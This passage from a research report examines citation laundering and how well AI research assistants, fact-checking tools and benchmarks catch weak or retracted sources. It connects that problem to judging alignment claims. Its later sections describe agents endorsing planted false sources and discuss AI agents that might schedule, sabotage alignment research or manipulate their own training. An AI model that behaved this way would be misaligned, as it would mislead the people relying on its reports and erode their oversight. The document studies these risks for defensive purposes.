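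Li and Aral tested a feature that might have made people more careful by highlighting passages according to the model's confidence in them. Trust fell both when only low-confidence passages were highlighted and when high-confidence passages were highlighted as well. The highlighting made people more suspicious in general, which is less useful than helping them tell good answers from bad ones.

### Warnings help with some tasks

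Another approach is to tell people that AI makes mistakes. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline.

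The result for summaries is encouraging, because checking a summary against its source can catch misattribution. But a reader who fully follows the warning could still accept a faulty experiment that the chatbot summarised correctly.

General lessons about AI may help less. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), high-school students solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not lower that rate. Scientific American also describes an experiment at the Wharton business school in which cash rewards and feedback after each item made people defer less to faulty AI, though they still sometimes deferred to it.

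Lawyers have strong incentives to check their citations, since courts punish them for citing cases that don't exist. Yet a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,400 cases from the past three years in which courts dealt with AI errors. When one Alabama lawyer was told that he had cited an invented precedent, he promised not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. The database mostly contains errors that somebody caught, and an invented case is easy to catch because anyone can look it up.

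Using AI to check facts may weaken readers' own ability to catch errors. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study that followed 67 people for four weeks. Those who relied on AI to verify facts became worse at spotting misinformation without it.

### Specialists miss errors in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists check deep-research reports when they have time and a reason to be careful. The specialists were PhD students who had published in the relevant field. Each wrote six research questions, received reports on them from deep-research agents, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

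The specialists judged about 40 claims per report. The researchers already knew whether 143 of the claims were true. Of these, 23 were true, and the researchers had altered the other 120 to introduce an error, such as an invented reference, a misattributed citation or an exaggerated conclusion. The specialists knew that the task included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

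The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 were false and only 23 were true. Even if the specialists wrongly rejected every true claim, they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. There were 15 reports, three per specialist, so the result seems to rest on only about five people.

The same specialists then reviewed AI checkers' verdicts and supporting evidence, and could change their answers. Each round used a better checker, and the specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first round, the AI's verdict corrected them on 22.4% of the claims and misled them on 2.8%. No comparison group re-examined the claims without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

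### Comparing a claim with the full text

Software can carry out the support check itself. Haan (2025), in *SemanticCite*, sets out a method that uses the whole cited document where it is available, and only the abstract where it isn't:

1. The software removes authors' names and reference marks from the citing sentence, leaving only the claim.
2. It splits the document into passages of up to 512 characters and retrieves up to 30 of them, half for similar meaning and half for shared words.
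3. A ranking model selects the three most relevant passages.
4. A language model compares them with the claim and labels the citation "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "uncertain". The user also sees the passages.

The "partially supported" label can help flag claims that omit a source's caveats. If the official's report had cited the quiet-tuning preprint, the software might have detected that the preprint's experiments covered only one small model. But the software bases its final judgement on roughly 1,500 characters, so it may miss a limitation described elsewhere in the paper.

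Haan tested three small models on about 112 citations, and the better two matched the reference labels about 66% of the time. GPT-4.1 had assigned those labels without human experts. The same models score 84% when near misses earn partial credit. This scoring gives two-thirds of a mark for calling an unsupported citation "partially supported", even though a reader might then leave the citation in. Haan gives no separate false-alarm rate.

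Removing authors' names also removes the distinction between finding a result and repeating it. "Lee found that quiet tuning works" and "Lee repeats that quiet tuning works" both become "quiet tuning works". The software would therefore accept a mere mention in a review as support just as readily as the original experiment, and would miss what Greenberg calls amplification.

### Searching beyond the cited source

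Huang and colleagues built an AI checker, DeepFact-Eval, that searches for evidence beyond a report's own citations. It reads the report for context, writes several search queries about a claim, summarises the documents it finds, and generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. It then either searches again or gives a verdict with reasons.

They compared it with several other checkers on 621 claims, including the 143 hidden ones. SAFE, an older tool, relies on short extracts from search results, while GPT-Researcher is a general research agent they adapted for checking. The last column below is estimated from their published accuracy, precision and recall.

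| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it rejected | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (GPT-4.1) | 55.9% | 59.4% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | 69.1% | 1.1% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | 11.8% | about 24% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | 8.1% | about 20% |

GPT-Researcher seldom raised a false alarm because it accepted almost every claim. DeepFact-Eval balanced false alarms and missed errors much better. Of the test claims that had not been altered, 27% were unsupported. In a report with 200 claims and that error rate, the GPT-5 version would flag about 43 of the 54 unsupported claims and about 12 of the 146 supported ones. Checking the report with the GPT-4.1 version, at $1.16 per claim, would cost about $230.

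The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists had revised the answer key after reading its verdicts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this process can fit a benchmark to the checker's tendencies. DeepFact-Eval also matched 84.6% and 82.0% of the answers in two older collections of claims that had not been revised this way, so its performance doesn't depend entirely on the revised key.

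The bigger problem for catching citation laundering is that the checker counts a claim as "supported" if one source backs it and no equally credible source contradicts it. Before the retraction, the review article on quiet tuning could have met that standard by itself, because nobody had published a failed test. The checker also searches the open web, where it may find a planted page and treat it as confirmation, as the checking agent in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could.

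### Finding the error in the paper itself

A checker that could spot flaws in a paper's reasoning would not need anyone else to contradict the paper. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability on 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 had rewritten parts of each paper to introduce an error that undermined one of its main claims. Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the same model could find after inserting it.

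Five models read the altered papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best. Its list included the error in 39.1% of papers, but the error was among its top three passages in only 19.2% and was its first choice in 9.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with ten guesses, finding the error in 19.8% of papers.

The main results don't include a false-alarm rate, which would be hard to measure because a flagged passage might contain a real mistake from the original paper. But GPT-5 typically listed nine passages, and in 61% of papers none of them matched the inserted error. Anyone using it this way would have to read many passages for each error it found.

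These rates don't estimate how many ordinary errors a model would catch, because the selection removed the easy ones. All five models also date from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

The inserted errors had to be detectable from the paper's text, so even a perfect score would not show that other errors get caught. The bug in the quiet-tuning experiment, for example, was in a scoring script. If the paper describes the method correctly and reports the numbers the script produced, the bug can be found only by running or reading the code.

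### A score for retracted citations

Journals have already marked some unreliable papers by retracting them. Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score that penalises AI systems for using such papers as support:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If there are no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. A system that discusses a retracted paper as retracted loses nothing.

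Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the scientific literature may often score about 0.998 because retracted papers are rare. Suppose a system answers 500 questions with four supporting citations each. All four papers supporting its answer about one disputed drug are retracted, while the other 499 answers cite none that are. Its overall score is 1 − 4/2,000 = 0.998, but its score on the disputed drug is 0.

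Retractions tend to cluster in disputed or fraud-prone topics, so Chauhan considers the score informative mainly there. Chauhan cites a study by Yao and colleagues in which 84 of 93 retracted stem cell articles turned up in answers from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok. Reporting the score separately for these topics would stop thousands of uncontroversial citations from hiding the failures.

The score would still have two other weaknesses. An answer with no citations gets a perfect score of 1, so the score has to be used alongside some measure of whether the answer gives any evidence. The score also counts only retracted papers. The official's report would score 1 too, because it cites a blog, a review article and a product page that repeat the retracted finding but have not been retracted.

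### Tracing citations to a shared origin

The checks differ in which of the four failures they can detect.

| Check | Ghost reference | Misattribution | Real source that is wrong | Shared origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own checks | If they look it up | If they read the source | Sometimes, from prior knowledge or reputation | Not observed |
| SemanticCite | Only because there is no document to compare | Yes | No | No |
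| DeepFact-Eval | Yes | Yes | If it finds a credible contradiction | No |
| Models tested on FLAWS | Not tested | Not tested | If the text reveals the error | No |
| Retraction-aware score | No | No | If a journal has retracted it | No |

None of these tools traces several citations to a common origin. SemanticCite judges each reference separately. Haan suggests that future versions should weigh several references together to recognise when partial support from each adds up to full support. Without a test for independence, that change could make laundering worse, because three copies of one finding might look like stronger evidence than a single copy. Deletion tests like Guo's show which source an answer depended on, but not where that source got its claim.

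Chauhan argues that following the citation graph could in principle expose replication laundering, but only if there are records of where each claim came from. A tool could automate the backward tracing that researchers did by hand for the irrigation statistics, but it would also have to recognise copied wording where there is no citation. Developers could try such a tool on the beta-amyloid literature, where Greenberg has already identified which of the 242 papers had their own data and which only repeated the claim.

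## Evidence from AI research itself

The AI literature also contains weak sources that people have cited as if they were strong. Some of these cases are easier to trace than the beta-amyloid claim because the people responsible have publicly explained what happened. An assistant that assesses an AI system has to search this literature, much of which is preprints and blog posts that no journal has reviewed.

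Two preprints show how a weak source can spread in AI research. One was a joke that readers took for a serious rebuttal, and the other reported a study that its author's university later disowned. They made claims about what AI can do and how it affects scientific work. Neither tested whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended.

### A joke that became a rebuttal

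In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models (language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) on planning puzzles of increasing difficulty. The paper reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain point.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. His reply has the date 10 June. Alex Lawsen worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he wrote the reply with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which appeared as first author under the name "C. Opus". Two of its arguments attracted most of the attention:

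- In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, and n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Fifteen disks take 32,767. A model that has to list every move may run out of space even if it knows the method.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have passed them.

Readers took the reply to the Apple paper seriously within days. On 13 June, *Research* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, presented it as an attempt to debunk the paper. The post attributed the reply to Lawsen and "C. Opus" of Anthropic, and added that the second name might refer to the model. Marcus wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that many AI enthusiasts were pointing to the reply as a refutation.

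Lawsen then explained in a post that he had meant the paper as satire, and Kellogg (2025) quoted the explanation in *Bluesky Thread* on 16 June. A researcher had told Lawsen that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about the same quality, which made him realise that readers could not tell his joke from a serious paper. The technology news site The Decoder reported that he also told readers the paper was full of errors.

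The explanation did not reach everyone. On 21 June, *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) quoted the abstract of *The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a new paper that had apparently come out that week. The abstract calls the work of "Opus and Lawsen" a "compelling critique" before disputing some of its conclusions. The new paper may have been finished before Lawsen's explanation was available. Even so, anyone who found the paper before the explanation would have had good reason to think the joke was an ordinary contribution to a scientific debate.

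The joke was also partly right. Marcus calls it riddled with errors and Kellogg thinks it identified real problems with the Apple paper, and they can both be correct. A river-crossing puzzle has a limited number of possible positions, so a computer can try them all to establish whether a solution exists, and nobody has to trust Lawsen or Claude on that point. An assistant that cited the whole reply as a refutation would repeat its mistakes, but discarding the reply because it was written as a joke would lose a criticism that anyone can check.

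Journals put retraction notices on the original paper, not on copies of it, but here the correction appeared in the news stories and was missing from the preprint. In a later version, Lawsen removed Claude's name because arXiv does not accept AI authors. He added a contribution statement that credits Claude with enough work to deserve first authorship but does not mention the joke. An agent that followed good practice by checking the original source could therefore be more misled than one that read the news.

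### The preprint that MIT disowned

The second preprint, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", had one author, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described the introduction of an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the preprint reported that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

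- In November 2024 Toner-Rodgers posted the preprint on arXiv, according to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* dates it to December. He also submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.
- The *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the findings. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* recalls that MIT itself had promoted the work and that it had impressed a Nobel laureate in economics.
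- In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science took concerns about it to the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the preprint acknowledged in a footnote. TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits* takes this detail from the *Wall Street Journal*.
- In early February MIT began a confidential review.
- On 27 March the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, issued a report on how generative AI is changing work. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists it among the documents on the case, which suggests that the preprint had reached lawmakers' advisers before MIT warned anyone in public.
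- On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to mark the preprint as withdrawn.

MIT believed that only an author could request a withdrawal from arXiv. It had told Toner-Rodgers to request one, but by 16 May he had not. MIT said he was no longer at the university, but student privacy law and its own policy prevented it from publishing the review's outcome. MIT has therefore rejected the data without telling readers what it found wrong with them.

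The announcement removes the preprint as evidence for or against the claim that AI tools speed up the discovery of materials. It also removes any support the newspaper stories seemed to add, since they all had the same origin.

Acemoglu and Autor went public because the preprint was already influencing "discussions and projections about the effects of AI on science". Projections are harder to correct than discussions, because a forecast that used the 44% figure to estimate how quickly AI will accelerate research may contain only the resulting date or growth rate. The ivermectin meta-analyses similarly reduced a doubtful trial to part of a percentage. A reader who had heard the news about MIT would still have to find the calculation to know that it affected the forecast.

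Software that looks for retractions might also miss this case. Gizmodo's subheading calls the preprint "retracted", but no journal had published it, so none could retract it. Chauhan's retraction-aware score would penalise a system for citing it only if someone had entered the withdrawal in the list of retractions the software uses.

Lawsen's joke was discredited in under a week, but the MIT preprint was not discredited for about six months. Part of the difference is probably that anyone with some mathematics could test Lawsen's arguments from the text, whereas the fault in the MIT preprint lay in an unnamed company's data, which other researchers could not inspect. Both would have passed a support check, because each contains the claims that people cited it for.

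A researcher could easily measure how far the two corrections have spread by asking several assistants whether anyone has refuted the Apple paper and how much AI increases the discovery of materials, then counting the answers that cite either preprint without a warning. A low count would be only mildly reassuring, because both corrections made the news and most weak preprints never get that much attention.

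### Can models tell good safety research from bad?

An assistant with good judgement about research might recognise a doubtful paper before a university disowns it. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested a related ability by asking whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They did this because laboratories may come to rely on AI to automate some of this research.

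The study began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted those proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

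Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

The benchmark therefore includes only clear preferences. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Scores from researchers outside that person's discussion pair agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. A second method puts human agreement at 83%, but it covers only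 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred choice 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%, all within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's advantage over guessing is slim.

Two biases account for some of the errors. Reversing the order of the two proposals in a pair changed the probability that a model assigned to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 was right 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where this second bias matters less. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 was right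 on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which is consistent with the published schedule of 150 minutes for 15 proposals. The commenter also objected that Fable 5 wrote little before answering and apparently could not search the web. More time and a search tool might raise both the researchers' and the models' scores, but this experiment can't show which would rise more.

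The main limitation is that the preferred choices are the ten researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which one researchers learned more from. A model with better judgement than the ten would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

### Why models do better with experiments

Another benchmark, released in October 2026, seems to point the other way. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. They gave it eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test chose an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, ran it and reported the results. The model then chose the next experiment, until it had used 40 hours on a single graphics processor or 120 hours had passed.

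Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem and no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard and compared how much computing time that expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing time and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier would be 2.

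Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3 at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The 95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, is wide but entirely above 1. The next model reported, Fable 5.1, had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval included 1, so it may not have beaten the experts.

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the contrast with *TASTE*. In *TasteVal* the problem is fixed, and a bad idea produces a bad result that the model can learn from before it tries again. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers. In *TASTE* the model must compare the value of different problems, sees no results, and answers only once.

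Differences between the models could also explain some of the contrast, because Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5. It was tested in a third benchmark, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), where models again had to choose before seeing the results. *rTaste* gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team of agents, each model proposed five small experiments per paper, predicted their outcomes and ranked them from most to least worthwhile. Other agents then attempted all the experiments.

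The models proposed 415 experiments, and judges that were also language models rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the judges' favourite more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that a model's top choice was better than the experiment it had listed first. Human experts may disagree with the AI judges about which experiments are valuable.

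| Benchmark | What the model chooses | Results seen before the next choice | What decides the score | Best or overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* | The better of two safety proposals | None | Experienced researchers' preferences | 60%, against an estimated 77% for researchers |
| *TasteVal* | The next experiment on a fixed problem | Those of every earlier experiment | Measured performance and computing time | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt |
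| *rTaste* | The best of its own five experiments | None | Ratings by AI judges | Better than random, not shown to beat the first one written |

Kanke's forecasts are also relevant to research assistants. A model that had searched the literature and could consult the paper's code predicted the experiments' outcomes no more accurately, as far as Kanke could measure, than a fresh copy that saw only the paper and the list of experiments.

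A similar split between designing research and choosing what to study has appeared outside computer science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Judging proposals is not judging sources

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can recognise an unreliable source. A proposal describes work that nobody has done, so it has no results to doubt and no chain of citations to follow. The 60% on *TASTE* therefore doesn't estimate how often a model would recognise a preprint like the one from MIT. That might be easier than the benchmark task, since a single search can now turn up the university's statement. Before 16 May 2025 it might have been much harder, because the paper described in detail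 data that outsiders could not see.

*TasteVal* avoids the problem in another way. Its models could use the internet, and a false claim on a web page might well have led a model to run a useless experiment. The experiment would then have failed, and the model could have moved on. Someone who asks an assistant for a literature review usually gets no such correction, because the assistant runs no experiments.

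Benchmarks of research judgement can even reward citation laundering if they use citations as the measure of quality. Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, rank papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gain citations:

V(t) = dC/dt

Here C is the total number of citations at time t. They regard this as a decent measure of how much a paper helped its field, and it has the advantage of needing no experts. But a preprint that is cited often for six months before its university disowns it would score well, and so would a joke paper that many authors cite to dispute it. A model that learned to predict citation velocity would partly be learning which claims people like to repeat.

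A direct test would plant a false source on an alignment question, since the rates from general research tasks and shopping questions may not carry over. A new training method is likely to be a data void, a topic with few sources, which would make a model more likely to rely on the planted one. But the model may also know enough about how language models work to find the claim implausible.

Researchers could invent a method like quiet tuning, plant a preprint about it in an agent's search results, and then repeat the test with a second document that reports a failed replication. In a separate session, they would show the same model the preprint and ask whether to believe it. If the model rejected the preprint when asked directly but endorsed it in a report, as happened in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a high score for judging alignment papers one at a time would be weak evidence that the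 model's reports on alignment were safe to rely on.

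## What this means for judging alignment claims with AI help

Anyone who asks an AI research assistant whether a model is safe needs to know how strong the evidence is, as well as what it says. The argument that assistants can overstate its strength has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI research assistants adopt claims from weak sources.
2. Alignment-relevant claims often have few origins, many of them preprints, company reports and forum posts.
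3. Repetition hides how few origins there are.
4. The people and software that review an assistant's report rarely trace its claims to their origins.
5. An assistant's report can therefore make the evidence about alignment look stronger than it is.

### Do better models resist weak sources?

In the experiments with planted documents, agents often endorsed false conclusions, but some models resisted much better than others. A natural objection is that the problem will disappear as models improve.

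The best evidence for this objection comes from *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), which tested twelve models on 100 sets of five web pages about invented subjects. In each set, all the pages traced back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established fact in 29–96% of cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 0–5%. Those five also accepted 79–100% of similar claims that had at least two independent primary sources, so they weren't simply rejecting every claim.

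In another test, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which pages cited which. GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus still treated one shared origin very differently from two independent ones. Claude Haiku and Sonnet, which had done well in the main test, now accepted most of the claims with a shared origin. In the main test, they had apparently been reacting to how unreliable the origin sounded. This matters for alignment research, where the weak origin may be a polished company preprint that doesn't sound unreliable.

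Even Claude Opus 4.8 does not reliably resist citation laundering. It laundered none of the 100 claims in *LaunderBench*, but it often recommended invented brands in HAE-GEO's shopping tests. *LaunderBench* gave the model the whole chain of pages, including the weak origin. In the shopping tests, the model had to search for evidence, and the planted pages led back to no visible origin. An agent researching an alignment question probably faces conditions more like those in the shopping tests. Jiao and colleagues also point out that developers often give the reading to cheaper models, so a claim may be laundered before the best model sees it.

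### How many origins do alignment claims have?

Much alignment research appears outside journals. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, notes that AI safety research often appears first on preprint servers, and that the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are central platforms in some communities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,178 papers and research posts on AI safety and reliability from major AI companies and research universities. Companies produced 383 of them, about a third, but the count covered only selected institutions, so this isn't their share of the whole field.

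Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (an attempt to make the system fail) of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 27.8%. The measure is also flawed, because replications normally come out after the original paper, so it can't cite them. Still, the result shows that someone who reads only the paper will usually find no outside confirmation of its central claim.

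These sources also reach governments without help from AI assistants. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. The research that commenters cited was almost evenly split between preprints and peer-reviewed articles.

None of these studies counts how many origins a particular alignment claim has, so this premise is the least well measured. Researchers could test it by tracing the citations behind one popular alignment finding, as Greenberg did for a claim about beta-amyloid.

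Developers keep much of their safety evidence to themselves. Their own staff can look at the raw results, so web searches may matter little to their decisions, but outsiders such as regulators and journalists have only what the company publishes. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that leading companies often reported results too vaguely to inform policy, and rarely tested models both with and without their safeguards. If a company publishes only a summary of a test, news stories and blog posts about the test will usually derive from that summary. Secrecy therefore makes it more likely that the many sources an outsider finds share one origin.

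### Repetition and review

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) measured how repetition distorts confidence. AI agents wrote reports on synthetic documents, and software combined the reports into an estimate with an uncertainty range. With one report, the range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same underlying evidence, it did so only 26.3% of the time, because the software treated each report as new evidence and made the range too narrow. The problem went away when the reports drew on enough separate evidence.

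Bara also proves that software with access only to the reports cannot, in general, distinguish copies from independent confirmation. Separate experiments can produce nearly identical write-ups, and accounts of the same experiment can look very different. A program that grouped similar reports failed to separate the two cases. The number of groups changed by about 1.4 when Bara varied how the reports presented the evidence, but by only 0.04 when the number of true origins changed fourfold. An assistant that only removes near-duplicate pages will therefore still count many restatements as separate evidence.

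Reviewers seldom make up for this, since the researchers Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched didn't trace claims to a shared origin, and neither did the checking tools covered earlier. But those researchers were using chatbots for everyday tasks, and people reviewing a safety decision may be more careful. Nobody seems to have studied how such reviewers check an AI-written report.

Human reviewers launder citations too. Researchers spread the beta-amyloid claim without AI, so replacing the assistant with a human expert does not guarantee a better count of the evidence. To find out which is worse, researchers would have to give human experts and AI assistants the same alignment question and count the original sources behind each report.

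Together, the premises support the conclusion that an assistant's report can overstate the evidence about alignment. They don't show how often this happens, because none of the experiments described here involved planting a false source on an alignment question.

### An example with ten citations

Suppose a company announces a training method that it says stops models from hiding their mistakes. An official asks an assistant whether the method works, and the assistant reports that ten sources support it:

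- the company's preprint
- eight restatements of the preprint: the company's blog post, two news stories, a newsletter, a forum summary, a consultant's briefing, a survey article and an encyclopedia entry
- a paper by a university group that repeated the experiment on another model with its own test questions

As with quiet tuning, the official gives the claim a 10% chance of being true before reading anything, and considers each successful experiment three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A failed replication halves the odds that the claim is true. The table shows what the official should conclude if the university's replication succeeded or failed.

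| How the official counts | Replication succeeded | Replication failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate findings | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| Two origins | 50% | 14% |
| Two origins, with less weight on the company's result | 33% | 8% |

Counting origins instead of documents reduces near certainty to about even odds. The difference is even more serious if the replication failed. An official who counts documents would still be 99.9% sure that the method works, because the preprint and its eight copies would outweigh the only independent test, which found that it didn't.

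The last row accounts for the company's interest in selling the method. It assumes the company would publish a success 60% of the time if the method works and 40% of the time if it doesn't, so its preprint multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

The result also depends on the quality of the replication. If the university group had used the company's scoring script, including its bugs, the replication might add nothing, leaving the probability at 25%. A large, careful replication that multiplied the odds by ten would raise the probability to 77%. The official therefore needs to study the replication closely, but the assistant's report lists it as one of ten sources.

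### Errors in an overall safety assessment

The official in this example has only one claim to judge. An overall safety assessment combines many claims, and AI agents may soon produce much of the research behind it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how such an assessment could go badly wrong.

One plan is for people and many copies of an AI agent, Agent N, to study how to align a more capable successor, Agent N+1. Their work produces an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, that is, not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

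This plan would fail if Agent N sabotaged the research, but Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside. They argue that even agents not trying to sabotage it could produce a convincing but wrong assessment, because alignment research includes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about alignment. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. If agents learn from human ratings of these judgements, they can learn the raters' mistakes. Reviewers with the same blind spots won't notice these mistakes, so systematic errors will remain in the research.

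An assessment can also go wrong by treating pieces of evidence as independent when their uncertainties are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Treated as independent, the papers make the risk look low. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. The overall assessment can therefore be far too confident even if each paper is sound and reports its uncertainty honestly.

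Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming and a 10% chance that the theory shared by the ten papers is wrong. If the theory is right, the papers will always show whether the agent is scheming. If it is wrong, all ten will look reassuring either way. Ten reassuring papers then leave a 9% chance of scheming, and a hundred that shared the theory would leave the same 9%. Someone who treated the ten papers as independent, and thought each was only three times as likely to be reassuring if the agent was safe as if it was scheming, would put the chance at about 0.002%.

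Citation laundering is a simpler version of this problem. Tracing citations would expose eight restatements of a preprint, but not the shared theory, because each of the ten papers traces back to its own experiment. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to spot in AI-produced research:

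- Training for human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model that takes it.
- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same errors.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review carefully.
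- Some arguments about very advanced AI may be too difficult for people to follow.

The evidence is strongest for shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers' model families classify pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

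effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 models and φ = 0.391, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. Kohli could not have raised that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6, by adding more similar models. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Panels of ten people had an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions, so people also shared errors, but less than the models did.

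Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Both studies used short questions with fixed answers, so the correlation in open-ended research could be higher or lower.

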